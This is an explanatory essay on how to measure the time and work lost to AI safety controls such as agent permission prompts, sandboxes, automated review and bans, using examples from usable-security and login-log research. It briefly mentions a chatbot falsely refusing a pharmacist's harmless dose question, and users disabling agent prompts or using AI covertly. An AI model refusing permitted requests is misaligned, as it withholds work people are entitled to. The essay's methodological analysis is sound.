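# Measuring the friction cost of AI safety controls without rigging the answer

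## What friction cost is and why estimates of it are disputed

The friction cost of an AI safety control is the time, effort and lost work that the control causes, compared with a stated baseline. A control is a rule or mechanism that limits, checks or delays what an AI tool or its user may do. Employers use estimates of friction cost to decide whether to keep, loosen or replace a control. Two people can study the same control and reach very different estimates without either making an arithmetic mistake. Much of the relevant research predates AI tools and comes from usable security, the study of how people deal with passwords, warnings and access rules. Newer studies mostly examine coding agents, which are AI programs that carry out software tasks by running commands and editing files themselves.

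### The controls

The most familiar control on a coding agent is the permission prompt, a request that a person approve or deny an action before the agent takes it. For example, if the agent needs to run a command to fix a bug, a box appears showing the developer the command. A sandbox is a closed environment that removes the need for most prompts because the agent cannot reach anything outside it. An agent in a sandbox without network access can rewrite a whole project without asking permission, but it cannot download a software library.

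In automated review, a model approves actions instead of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A reviewing model checks the riskier actions before they run. When it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks the user for input.

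In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed the controls in 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit the agent's scope, for example to certain folders, 15 had approval prompts, and 14 had written policies. The paper found no product in which a model checked actions against what the user intended. That finding is now out of date, because Anthropic made its automated review the default on several plans in August.

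Other controls apply to any AI tool. One is refusal, where the model itself declines a request. For example, a pharmacist setting an alarm threshold might ask a chatbot for the toxic dose of a drug and get no answer. Because the request was harmless, this is also a false block. Another is a ban on a tool or a kind of data. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) recounts that Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

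Compulsory human review means a person must check AI output before anyone uses it. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied having such a requirement. If an employer adopts such a rule, it shifts the friction cost from the person using the AI to the colleague who checks the output, so a study that timed only the junior engineers would miss most of it.

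### Where the time goes

Handling time is the time a person spends reading a request, deciding and clicking. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission prompts and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee found it exhausting to check each request. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. These burdens were described, not timed, but they show that minutes alone are an incomplete measure because handling requests also wears out people's attention.

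Waiting is different, because the person may be doing something else. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer whose work across several code repositories used to stall on folder-access approvals. If a prompt sits open for forty minutes while the developer is in a meeting, the agent is delayed by forty minutes, but the developer may spend only five seconds on the prompt. Interruption is the time and effort it takes to get back to earlier work. Wang and colleagues note that a single job, such as reorganizing an application's login code, can set off dozens of prompts, each of which pulls the developer away from other work. They rank approval prompts as the most burdensome of the widely used controls, though this ranking is a judgment rather than a measurement.

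When a control blocks work, that work either never gets done or gets done by a longer route. How much is lost varies greatly with the control. Anthropic writes that under automated review, an agent usually has to retry only once after a false block. Retrying is not possible under a company-wide ban.

Setup time is easy to overlook because someone other than the developer often does the setup. Under Anthropic's configuration guide, administrators list the repositories, storage and web domains their organization trusts, so that automated review stops blocking routine internal operations. An hour spent on that list counts as intervention time, which is all the time a person spends on a control, but it will not appear in any developer's record of prompts.

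That leaves workarounds, which take time to find and use, and which also change how much protection the control gives.

### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees' decisions depended on the actual and expected costs and benefits to themselves, and on what they thought the costs and benefits were to the company. The researchers proposed treating willingness to comply as a budget. They found that people follow security rules up to a certain point, after which compliance falls. Organizations should therefore spend the budget where compliance matters most.

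Past some limit, extra friction reduces protection as well as output, because staff follow the rules less often. This complicates the usual view that an organization gives up time in exchange for protection. Suppose a review rule would catch 80 of every 100 harmful changes if staff always followed it, but they follow it half the time. It catches about 40. A stricter version that would catch 90, but that staff follow only a third of the time, catches 30. The seventeen interviews make such a limit plausible, but they don't show where it lies, or whether a prompt every ten seconds uses up staff's willingness to comply in the same way as a password change every few months.

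*“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), a later paper from the same group, used 126 interviews at an energy company and 1,256 survey responses to examine what people do once the budget runs out. Half of the employees had shared passwords to give colleagues quick access to systems, and 53% had carried sensitive data on personal, unencrypted USB drives. One survey question described a team with a deadline, files that some members could not open, and an access process that took about a week. The most common answer, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the restricted files to the whole group. Those respondents rated this a serious breach, at four out of five, so they knew it was risky.

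Kirlappos and colleagues separate rules that take too much time or effort to follow from rules that nobody could follow, such as an instruction to use an encrypted drive too small for the files. For the first kind, the friction cost is the time the employee would have lost by complying. For the second, it is either the loss of the whole task or whatever time and effort the workaround takes.

*Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) gave the name “shadow security” to the measures that staff improvise when they care about security but find the official route unworkable. Of 118 interviewees, 47 described security rules slowing their main work and 53 described rules blocking it. Thirteen mentioned using colleagues' accounts. One described a newcomer who used other people's logins while waiting about four months for access. Some asked outside senders to rename files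 so that they would get past the filter. Managers often tolerated these workarounds, and the security department heard little about them. The researchers point out that organizations do not track the effort security takes and may take a lack of complaints as proof that all is well.

It is unclear how far the two papers' findings generalize. The papers rest on largely the same round of interviews at one company, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The interviewees answered a notice in a staff newsletter and received about $40, and people with a grievance about security may have been quicker to reply.

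Something similar seems to happen with AI. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who set a coding agent to approve everything because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session, and by Anthropic's count a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts off. Bans also produce hidden use, as some interviewees described in *“Game Changer” or “Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance”?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals. They used AI tools secretly where their employer prohibited them. One said there was sometimes no choice, since finding a chat message during a meeting would otherwise mean pressing a string of buttons while everyone waited. Another, whose company did allow some models, described the work only vaguely for fear of new restrictions.

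Not all unapproved use is a response to friction, though. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% of 2,003 UK employees surveyed had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. Asked why, 41% said they were used to the tools in their private lives, and 28% said their company offered no approved option. Only the second reason points to a gap the employer created. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre partly blames policies that fail to meet business needs, and advises organizations to reduce unapproved use without expecting to eliminate it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

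Workarounds make a control's friction look low. A prompt that users have switched off takes none of their time. If half of a department ignores a ban, the measured loss of output will be roughly half what it would be under full compliance, but the ban will also provide less protection.

### Who gains from which answer

Teams under delivery pressure gain from a high estimate. Kirlappos and colleagues observe that employers mostly reward them for output and seldom for security. A control that slows work also gives these teams a respectable reason for a late project. Companies that sell tools with less friction gain too. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that, among business customers who adopted automated review, people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Microsoft, which sells enterprise AI, published its figures on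 unapproved AI together with a statement by its UK chief executive that only “enterprise-grade” AI gives employees what they want.

The people who own a control, by contrast, want its friction cost to look low. A security department chose the rule and has to defend it, while other departments lose the hours. Cormac Herley, a security researcher, once remarked that security people value customers' time at zero. The control's seller also wants the cost to look low. Anthropic's customer story reports that automated review blocked something in roughly 10% of one team's sessions, and presents this as evidence that the review did useful work without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure can't establish that, because it doesn't show how many blocks were mistaken or how long each took to get past.

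Anthropic has an interest in finding that permission prompts cause a lot of friction and that its automated review causes little. It may well be right about both. Its interest is a reason to check how it arrived at its estimates, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

Estimates can be biased even when everyone is honest. A developer who remembers losing an afternoon to a blocked deployment and a security officer who remembers a quiet quarter with few complaints can both be right. An analyst with several defensible ways to count friction will tend to stop looking once the result seems about right, and what seems right depends on the analyst's role.

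### The terms behind the numbers

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline, the situation the control is compared with. Automated review, for example, probably saves time compared with a prompt for every risky command, but it adds retries and a little delay compared with no control at all. Two analysts studying the same tool in the same week can therefore report saved time and lost time, and both can be correct.

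Estimates of friction cost usually rely on log data, which are a system's timestamped records of what users and tools did, or on self-report, which is what people say about their own time, effort or output. A log can show that a prompt stayed open for forty minutes, but not that the developer was in a meeting. The developer can report the meeting, but has to remember it and estimate everything else.

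A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the people who enter a group differ from those who stay out. Anthropic's 25% figure could partly reflect one. Developers who chose automated review may have already been more productive, or may have had long, routine tasks that suit it, in which case some of the difference would exist without the tool. A randomized trial addresses this by assigning people to controls at random, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start. The groups' conditions must also match in every respect except the control being tested. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had participants supervise an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day. Every group saw the same descriptions of the actions, and the only difference was which actions needed approval, ran automatically or were automatically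 blocked.

A confidence interval shows how much chance in sampling could affect an estimate. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of 107 respondents said they read permission requests carefully. The 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 38% to 57%. If researchers drew many random samples of this size and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. The interval reflects only sampling chance, so it doesn't account for the effects of recruiting through Reddit, LinkedIn and professional contacts, or for respondents who overestimate how carefully they read.

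Finally, "the average" can mean the median or the mean. Suppose nine developers out of ten lose 5 minutes a week to a control and the tenth loses four hours waiting for access. The median, the middle value when the losses are sorted, is 5 minutes. The mean, the total divided by the number of people, is 28.5 minutes. Multiplied across a thousand such developers, the median gives a loss of about 83 hours a week and the mean gives 475. The mean is the right figure for total time lost, while the median describes an ordinary developer's week. But in a sample of ten, the mean depends heavily on whether a developer with a long wait happened to take part.

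## Deciding what to count and fixing it before the data come in

An analyst who chooses between the mean and the median after seeing both knows which one helps the argument. The same problem arises with the baseline, the kinds of lost time to include and the records to leave out. An organization can settle all of these before anyone collects data, starting by identifying the decision that the estimate will inform. *Service Costing in Government*, a UK government guide to working out what public services cost, puts that step before building a model or gathering data. An employer deciding whether to replace permission prompts with automated review needs to know the difference in friction between those two controls. An employer deciding how many senior engineers to assign to compulsory review mostly needs to know how many hours the reviewers spend.

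### The parts of the total

The friction cost of a control over a week or a month is the sum of a few parts:

> cost per period = people × [events × (handling + waiting not put to other use + recovery) + blocked work + workarounds] + setup and upkeep

"People" means everyone the control burdens, including colleagues who review the output. An event is one occasion when a person has to deal with the control, such as a prompt or a refusal. Recovery is the time lost to interruption. Waiting counts only when the person has nothing else useful to do, for example when a developer comes back from a meeting, approves a prompt and then has to wait while the agent finishes. Blocked work is counted as the working time that the lost output was worth. Upkeep means keeping the control's rules current after setup.

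Suppose 100 developers each get 40 prompts a week. Each prompt takes 10 seconds to handle and causes 20 seconds of idle waiting and 30 seconds of recovery, so each developer loses 40 minutes. Blocked work takes another 15 minutes and workarounds take 5, which brings the loss to an hour per developer, or 100 hours in total. Administrators spend another 10 hours on upkeep. The total time lost is 110 hours a week, but an analyst who timed only the handling would report about 11 hours.

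Governments have long measured the cost of regulations in a similar way. The SCM Network's *International standard cost model manual* (2005) describes how to measure businesses' paperwork activity by activity, so that officials can see which details of a regulation are the most burdensome. Measuring each part of a control's friction is useful for the same reason. If most of a prompt's friction comes from recovering afterward, shortening the message will save little, while grouping ten prompts into one could save a lot.

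Every term can be too low or too high, and the usual mistakes differ from term to term.

| Term | What makes it too low | What makes it too high |
|---|---|---|
| People | Leaving out reviewers | Counting everyone with a license, including people who never use the tool |
| Events | Counting only the prompts that people denied | Counting actions that the system approved by itself |
| Waiting | Leaving it out | Counting all the time a prompt stayed open |
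| Recovery | Leaving it out | Adding a fixed amount per prompt, even when ten arrive together |
| Blocked work | Leaving it out because no finished task appears in the log | Counting tasks that people merely postponed |
| Workarounds | Leaving them out because staff hide them | Counting a task as lost when a workaround completed it |
| Setup and upkeep | Leaving them out because administrators do them | Charging a year's setup to the first month |

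Analysts most often leave out recovery, blocked work, workarounds and setup, because a log of prompts contains none of them directly. Each omission lowers the total, so an analyst who wants a low estimate can report only what is in the log. Getting a high estimate requires counting something twice or treating open prompts as lost time, which a careful reader is more likely to notice.

Leaving an unmeasured term out of the sum treats it as zero. The UK government guide tells users to record missing data and unsupported assumptions and explain how they affect the result. For a control, that could mean writing "blocked work: not measured, probably between 0 and 30 minutes per developer per week" and giving the total as a range.

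Multiplying averages together can also give the wrong total. If one developer gets 100 prompts a week and clears each in 2 seconds, and another gets 10 and takes 20 seconds over each, both spend 200 seconds a week, for a total of 400. The average developer gets 55 prompts, and the average of the two handling times is 11 seconds. Multiplying 2 people by 55 prompts by 11 seconds gives 1,210 seconds, about three times the true figure. This happens because the person with the most prompts is also the fastest. Averaging handling time over prompts instead of people gives about 3.6 seconds and the correct total.

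The time a control saves by preventing an accident does not belong in its friction cost. If a prompt stops an agent from deleting a database, the days of repair it avoids are part of the protection it provides. An analyst who lists those days as a benefit and also subtracts them from the friction cost counts them twice.

### Compared with what

The identity gives the time lost under one set of arrangements. Friction cost is the difference between that time and the time lost under a baseline. Four baselines are common: no control, the next-best control the employer would otherwise adopt, an existing control working as its designers intended, and the existing control as people actually use it.

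Suppose a company is considering automated review, under which each developer would lose 20 minutes a week to retries and delays. It now uses permission prompts, which would take each developer an hour a week if everyone answered them all. Most developers have switched them off for routine work, so the actual loss is 15 minutes. The company could also use a sandbox, and the loss would then be 12 minutes.

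| Baseline | Minutes lost per week under the baseline | Friction cost of automated review against it |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 20 minutes more |
| Sandbox, the next-best control | 12 | 8 minutes more |
| Prompts as designed | 60 | 40 minutes less |
| Prompts as people use them | 15 | 5 minutes more |

A vendor of automated review could truthfully advertise that it saves 40 minutes, and a developer who dislikes it could truthfully complain that it adds 20. But to choose, the company needs to know that automated review would take 5 minutes longer than current practice and 8 minutes longer than the sandbox.

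"No control" is the right baseline only if the employer could choose it. If a customer's contract requires some check on AI-written code, the baseline should be another check that the contract allows. The no-control baseline may also be above zero. A careful developer without prompts will still look over some of the agent's commands, and that time should be subtracted from the friction cost of the prompts.

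The designed version is useful for a different decision, whether to enforce a rule that people currently ignore. Enforcing the prompts would add 45 minutes per developer per week, raising the total from 15 minutes to 60. The protection figure has to come from the same version as the friction figure. If a security department reports the 15 minutes spent on prompts in actual use alongside the protection they would give if everyone answered them, no version of the control has both.

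### What counts as output

Blocked work is the hardest term to fill in because it requires a definition of output, which software researchers have argued about for decades. One influential answer is SPACE, a 2021 framework named for its five dimensions of productivity. Satisfaction and well-being concern how people feel about their work. Performance is the outcome, such as whether the code works reliably. Activity is a count of things done, such as pull requests. Communication and collaboration cover how people work together, and efficiency and flow cover whether work proceeds without interruptions and delays. A rule that senior engineers must review AI-written code could easily reduce activity, improve performance and interrupt the senior engineers at the same time.

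The framework's six authors recommend measuring at least three dimensions and including at least one measure of people's perceptions. In Engineering Enablement's *Five years later* (2026), Brian Houck, one of the six, describes a panel where they looked back on the framework. They thought activity counts had become more misleading because one developer with many agents can now produce a huge number of pull requests, and the number alone indicates almost nothing about quality. Anthropic's figure of 25% more pull requests under automated review is one such count.

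Thomas Zimmermann, another author, argued on the panel that five dimensions make it harder to play politics with the data, since they often point in different directions. That is true if the analyst has to report all of them. An analyst who measures five things and chooses the headline afterward has five chances to find a convenient one. Houck mentions that some organizations bundle metrics as a safeguard, so that nobody can push one up without answering for the others. A team measuring an AI control might always report the number of pull requests together with the share that colleagues later had to undo.

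Measures that sound alike can give different results, even in a simple survey. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commit*, asked developers at the bank BNY Mellon how satisfied they were with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and how much time it saved them each week. Of the engineers who answered, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, but around 60% reported saving less than an hour. The correlation between the two answers was 0.34, so one answer accounts for only about 12% (0.34 squared) of the variation in the other. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied but reported saving 30 minutes a week, while more than 100 reported saving over two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied.

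Copilot is a tool rather than a control, but a study of prompts could show the same gap. A security department could ask developers whether they are satisfied with the prompts, a delivery team could ask the same developers how much time they lose to them, and each could get the answer it hoped for. Both of the bank's questions also relied on self-report. Chen and colleagues wanted to use records, such as how often developers accepted Copilot's suggestions, but could not get them reliably for everyone.

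They also asked 11 developers and managers what productivity with an AI assistant should mean, and drew six factors from the answers: self-sufficiency, frustration and mental effort, the rate and quality of finished tasks, ease of peer review, technical expertise, and a sense of ownership of the code. According to the researchers, self-sufficiency, expertise and ownership are missing from both SPACE and the software delivery metrics known as DORA. Several interviewees worried that junior developers accept code because it works and never learn why it does. One interviewee said that when something breaks, the person who wrote most of the code knows where to look.

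If those worries are justified, some of the time that a control takes is not wasted. A developer who has to approve each command may read it and learn how the system works, or may click "approve" without reading and learn nothing. A study that measures only finished tasks over four weeks cannot distinguish the two. The interviews are useful for choosing what to measure, but they are not evidence of how large the effects are. They cover one bank and one assistant, and the researchers left out agents that work more independently.

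### One data set, 29 answers

Analysts still have many choices to make after the measure is settled. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave the same data to 29 teams, 61 analysts in all, and asked each team whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and every referee they had met in their careers. The teams first worked separately. Then, without seeing the results, they commented on one another's methods and could revise their own.

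The teams reported their results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.31 means the odds of a red card are 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. Estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive relationship, and the other nine found no significant relationship. The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the factors an analysis adjusts for, such as a player's position or height.

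The full range makes the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was. The two highest estimates were extremely uncertain, and the confidence interval for the estimate of 2.93 ran from 0.11 to more than 78. Twenty-four of the 29 estimates fell between 1.02 and 1.48. Still, a reader who saw only one of the analyses would have had about a 31% chance of reading that there was no significant relationship.

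Prior beliefs, statistical expertise and quality of methods did not account for the spread. Team leaders' beliefs before seeing the data were not significantly related to their teams' results. The nine teams with the most statistical expertise varied about as much as the rest. Teams whose methods were rated higher by their peers had a median estimate of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for those rated lower.

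Some of the disagreement came from choices that look minor, such as whether to adjust for a player's club and league. Several teams did, and one team leader noticed that this might explain why some teams had found nothing significant. The analysts then argued about whether the adjustment was sound, because the data listed each player's club only at the time of collection, while the red cards came from whole careers. A study of prompts could have the same problem if it adjusted for each developer's current team when half the developers had changed teams since the prompts appeared.

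The question's ambiguity probably contributed too. It can mean the overall difference between two groups of players, or the difference that remains between players who are alike in position, age and build. "How much time does the control add?" is at least as ambiguous, so the baseline and the terms of the identity have to be defined first.

### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means making a dated record of the measures and the analysis before seeing the data. The record can be public, or it can be an internal document that the analyst can't quietly change later. For a friction cost, it should contain at least the main measure, the exclusions and the smallest cost that would change the decision. A short version might read:

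> We will measure the mean minutes lost per developer per week under permission prompts and under the sandbox, over eight weeks. We will exclude days when the agent is unavailable and developers who join partway through. We will replace the prompts if the mean is at least 30 minutes higher under them than under the sandbox.

A team can name one main measure and still follow the advice to measure several dimensions. It can also collect satisfaction scores and defect counts, and should list them in the plan. But if the main measure disappoints someone, the team cannot make one of the others the headline result instead.

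Exclusions often look like routine data cleaning, but they can change the result substantially. Dropping every prompt that stayed open for more than ten minutes removes those left open by developers who were in meetings, but also those from developers who were stuck. Dropping developers who switched the prompts off lowers the estimate, because the developers who remain are those who minded the prompts least. An analyst who makes these choices after seeing the totals can find a plausible reason to keep or drop the data.

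The decision threshold can come from simple arithmetic. Suppose the sandbox protects about as well as the prompts, and moving 100 developers to it would take 500 hours of work. If the company wants that time back within ten weeks, the move has to save 50 hours a week, or 30 minutes per developer. If nobody records the threshold before the data come in, a delivery manager who sees a result of 25 minutes can claim the threshold was always 20, and a security manager can claim it was always 40.

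A threshold also makes the confidence interval useful. If the estimate is 45 minutes with an interval from 35 to 55, the company should replace the prompts. If it is 20 minutes with an interval from 12 to 28, the prompts can stay. An estimate of 35 with an interval from 20 to 50 is inconclusive, and the plan should already specify what happens then, such as collecting eight more weeks of data. A study of thousands of developers could also find a statistically significant loss of two minutes, which is far too small to matter.

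Silberzahn and colleagues explain that preregistration prevents p-hacking, which is choosing among analyses according to which one gives a significant result. It also prevents a subtler problem, in which an analyst runs only one test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. They point out that it would not have made their 29 teams' results agree, because each team could have registered a different and equally defensible plan.

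### Agreeing on the plan with an opponent

A preregistered definition can still be biased. A security department could register "handling time only" as its main measure, follow the plan exactly and report a tenth of the real friction. *Keep your enemies close* argues that open-science rules in general have this weakness. They impose some discipline, but they cannot stop researchers from choosing definitions that protect a favored theory. The paper proposes adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design the study together.

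Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman tried a protocol for this and published it in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about an error in judging probability. People who read a description of Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student, tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig expected the error to disappear if people instead estimated how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, as long as the wording was clear. Kahneman expected it to persist with one of the wordings Hertwig proposed. Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data.

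The error appeared in the first experiment, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig then proposed removing an unrelated item from the questionnaire, and the error disappeared with his wording. Kahneman proposed adding five unrelated items, and the error came back. They still disagreed about what the results meant, but they had found that the outcome depended on a detail of the questionnaire they hadn't originally disputed.

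Several of the protocol's rules apply directly to a dispute over a control. Before the study, each side names results that would change its mind, at least partly, and explains how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter records these predictions so that nobody can misremember them, and keeps control of the data. Both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more. The two sides agree to write a joint report, with separate discussions if they still disagree, and the arbiter may publish with only one side if the other withdraws.

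In a company, the opponents might be the head of a delivery team and the security manager who owns the control, with a finance analyst as arbiter. The delivery head will insist on counting recovery and blocked work, while the security manager will refuse to count the time a prompt sat open through lunch. Each has a motive to look for errors the other would rather overlook. The Adversarial Collaboration Project, a university program that promotes the method, asks the two sides to begin by describing each other's position in terms the other accepts as fair. This would quickly show whether they have the same baseline in mind.

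For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, largely because agreeing on methods took so long. Conflicts were rare and mostly minor, and 27 said they would do it again. About a third said someone's beliefs had shifted, but none said the results had favored the other side. One arbiter analyzed the data without knowing which group was which, a precaution that would be easy to copy when comparing two controls.

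These scholars had all finished or nearly finished their projects, so the study can't show how often such efforts fail. They were also free to quit, while a security manager and a delivery head may report to the same executive, who may already have a preferred answer. Agreement between the two means less if neither was free to object.

### Running every reasonable analysis

Opponents will not agree on every choice, and some choices have no single right answer. For these, Silberzahn and colleagues favor giving the data to many teams, but their own project took well over a year. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, they recommend a multiverse analysis or a specification curve for researchers who can't recruit that many analysts. Both involve running every defensible analysis and showing all the results.

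To do this for permission prompts, the two sides list the choices they could not settle. They might have three cutoffs for how long an open prompt counts as waiting, three ways to estimate recovery, and disagreements over whether to include new employees and whether to include the week of a major outage. The analyst computes an estimate for each of the 36 combinations (3 × 3 × 2 × 2), sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the 30-minute threshold. If all 36 fall above it, the remaining disagreements don't affect the decision. If half fall below it, and which half depends on how recovery was estimated, the two sides know they need to measure recovery better.

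The baseline should stay the same across all 36. Time lost compared with a sandbox and time lost compared with no control are different quantities, and mixing them produces a wide range that doesn't reflect real uncertainty about either.

If 30 of 36 analyses put the friction cost above the 30-minute threshold, that doesn't make it 83% likely that the true cost is above it, because all the analyses use the same data and many are nearly identical. Someone could also tilt the count by adding ten small variations of a favorable analysis, so both sides should agree on the list of analyses before anyone runs them. Even if all 36 estimates agree, they can still be wrong. If none of them includes blocked work, each is too low by the value of that work.

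## Measuring time, failures and recovery from logs

Logs are a convenient source of data for the friction cost formula because they already contain timestamps and don't rely on anyone's memory. But engineers design logs for finding faults, so one moment of friction can produce twenty entries or none. Researchers have dealt with this problem most thoroughly in login security. Many employers and universities require two-factor authentication, in which a person enters a password and then proves their identity a second way, usually with a phone. Like a permission prompt, a login request on a phone takes a few seconds, keeps coming back, and stops the person from continuing until they answer it.

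### Turning entries into events

Hastings, Bolger and colleagues, in *Transforming Raw Authentication Logs into Interpretable Events*, worked with sign-in logs from the University of Tulsa. Each entry had 44 fields, and a single login could produce dozens of entries, many of them from background processes that the person never saw. The researchers wanted one record per login attempt, as the person experienced it. Their method has four steps:

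1. Replace names and usernames with a number, so that an analyst can follow one person's entries without knowing who it is.
2. Classify each entry by what the person would have noticed. Three of the researchers sorted 127 error codes into user errors (such as a wrong password), configuration errors that the user can't fix (such as an account without the right role), suspected attacks, and interrupts. An interrupt is a normal step that the software labels a failure or interruption, such as sending the user on to the phone check.
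3. Drop duplicates, attacks and anything that a program did by itself.
4. Sort the remaining entries by person and time, and start a new event whenever more than 90 seconds pass between entries.

Here is how that would work on an invented morning:

| Time | Entry | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | Wrong password | Starts an event with one user error |
| 9:00:00 | Wrong password, identical entry | Drops it as a duplicate |
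| 9:00:15 | Password correct, phone check required | Keeps it as an interrupt |
| 9:00:20 | Mail program checks for messages | Drops it as background |
| 9:01:15 | No answer to the phone check | Adds a second user error |
| 9:05:15 | Phone check approved | Starts a new event, because four minutes have passed |

The result is a failed login lasting 75 seconds, a gap of four minutes and then a successful login. With a limit of five minutes instead of 90 seconds, the same entries would become one successful login lasting over five minutes, and no failure. The limit therefore determines whether a delay counts as a failure or as slowness, so an analyst should set it in the preregistered plan.

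In the Tulsa logs, an event's duration runs from its first entry to its last. The logs have no entry for the moment when the phone request appears, so a smooth login has a duration of zero seconds, even though the person had to pick up a phone and respond. Duration therefore measures only the extra time that errors and interruptions add.

Cleaning the logs can change a result more than any later statistical choice. Reynolds, Samarin and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Measurement of Systemic 2FA Usability*, studied more than 37 million log events from the University of Illinois and UC Berkeley. One Berkeley "user" was a runaway testing script with 913,180 failed logins. All other Berkeley users combined had about 1.16 million failures, so leaving the script in would have raised the count by nearly 80%. An analyst should report how many entries each cleaning step removed, and why.

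The same steps work for a coding agent. Handling starts when a prompt appears and ends when the developer answers it. Actions the system approved automatically count as background, and three quick attempts at the same blocked command count as one event. Timing gets harder when a developer runs several agents in parallel, because the waits overlap.

### When one tap became two digits

After the 2021–22 academic year, Tulsa changed how its phone app approved logins. Users had previously tapped to approve or deny a notification, but now they had to type a two-digit number from the login screen into the app. People logging in on the same phone had to switch back and forth between the login screen and the app. Nothing changed for users who got their codes by text message. *Quantifying costs of enhanced security in multifactor authentication* (Hastings, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared mid-November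 through May before the change with the same months a year later.

Mean duration understates the friction added by the new procedure. It rose only from 3.5 to 4.2 seconds per login, but it leaves out most of the work of typing in the number. Failures and "time away", the gap between a failed login and the same person's next attempt, rose much more.

| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
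| Failed logins, app | 10.2% | 17.9% | +7.7 points |
| Failed logins, text message | 2.6% | 4.8% | +2.2 points |
| Mean time away, app | 34.9 minutes | 81.3 minutes | +46.4 minutes |
| Mean time away, text message | 10.3 minutes | 24.3 minutes | +14.0 minutes |

The time-away averages appear to cover every login, with successful ones counted as zero. In the first year even the 90th percentile for app logins was zero, which would make no sense if the figures covered only failures. Dividing the averages by the failure rate gives roughly 342 minutes per failed app login before the change and 454 after. After the change, app users failed about 75% more often, and each failure led to a gap about a third longer.

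Text-message users are a baseline for whatever else changed between the two years. Their time away rose by 14.0 minutes although their procedure stayed the same. If app users' time away would have risen by the same amount without the two-digit code, the code accounts for the other 32.4 minutes of their 46.4-minute increase per login.

That subtraction assumes that the other changes added the same number of minutes for everyone. They may instead have multiplied everyone's time away by the same factor. Text users' time away grew by a factor of 2.36. Multiplying the app users' earlier 34.9 minutes by 2.36 gives 82.3, slightly more than the 81.3 minutes they had, so on this assumption the code added no time. The failure rates have the same problem, since they rose by a factor of 1.85 for text messages and 1.75 for the app. Two years of averages aren't enough to tell which assumption is right.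 Data from several earlier periods would help, because it would show whether the two groups usually change by similar amounts or in similar proportions.

### Why time away is not all lost work

Even if the code caused all of the 32.4 minutes, they don't measure lost work. Someone who fails to log in at 5:30 p.m., goes home and tries again at 8:30 the next morning leaves a gap of 900 minutes. If half of all failures went like that and the other half took 8 minutes to retry, the average would be 454 minutes, the same as the figure after the change. Students also go to class, and staff go to lunch or do work that needs no login. The researchers capped gaps at 1,000 minutes when calculating the averages, because several reached 14,000 minutes, or almost ten days.

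An analyst could estimate the time lost more accurately by counting only gaps within working hours and comparing them with the person's usual gap between logins. If someone normally logs in every three hours, a three-hour gap after a failure is little evidence that the failure delayed them.

The result also depends on which logins are counted. Only 17% of attempted logins used the app, and most of the rest came from remembered devices, which often skipped the second check and almost never failed. Spread over all logins, the 32.4 minutes falls to about 5.5.

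### What the regression adds

Hastings and colleagues also ran a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other factors constant. It used 210,167 weekly records from people who were active in both years. In simplified form, for person *i* in week *t*:

> ln(time away)ᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + b × ln(app logins)ᵢₜ + c × postₜ × ln(app logins)ᵢₜ + other factors + errorᵢₜ

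Here αᵢ is whatever stays constant about a person, such as their attitude to risk, and δₜ is the effect of the week. "Post" is 0 before the change and 1 after it. Subtracting each person's average from both sides removes αᵢ, so the estimate comes from comparing people with themselves. The coefficient b describes the first year, and c is how much b changed in the second.

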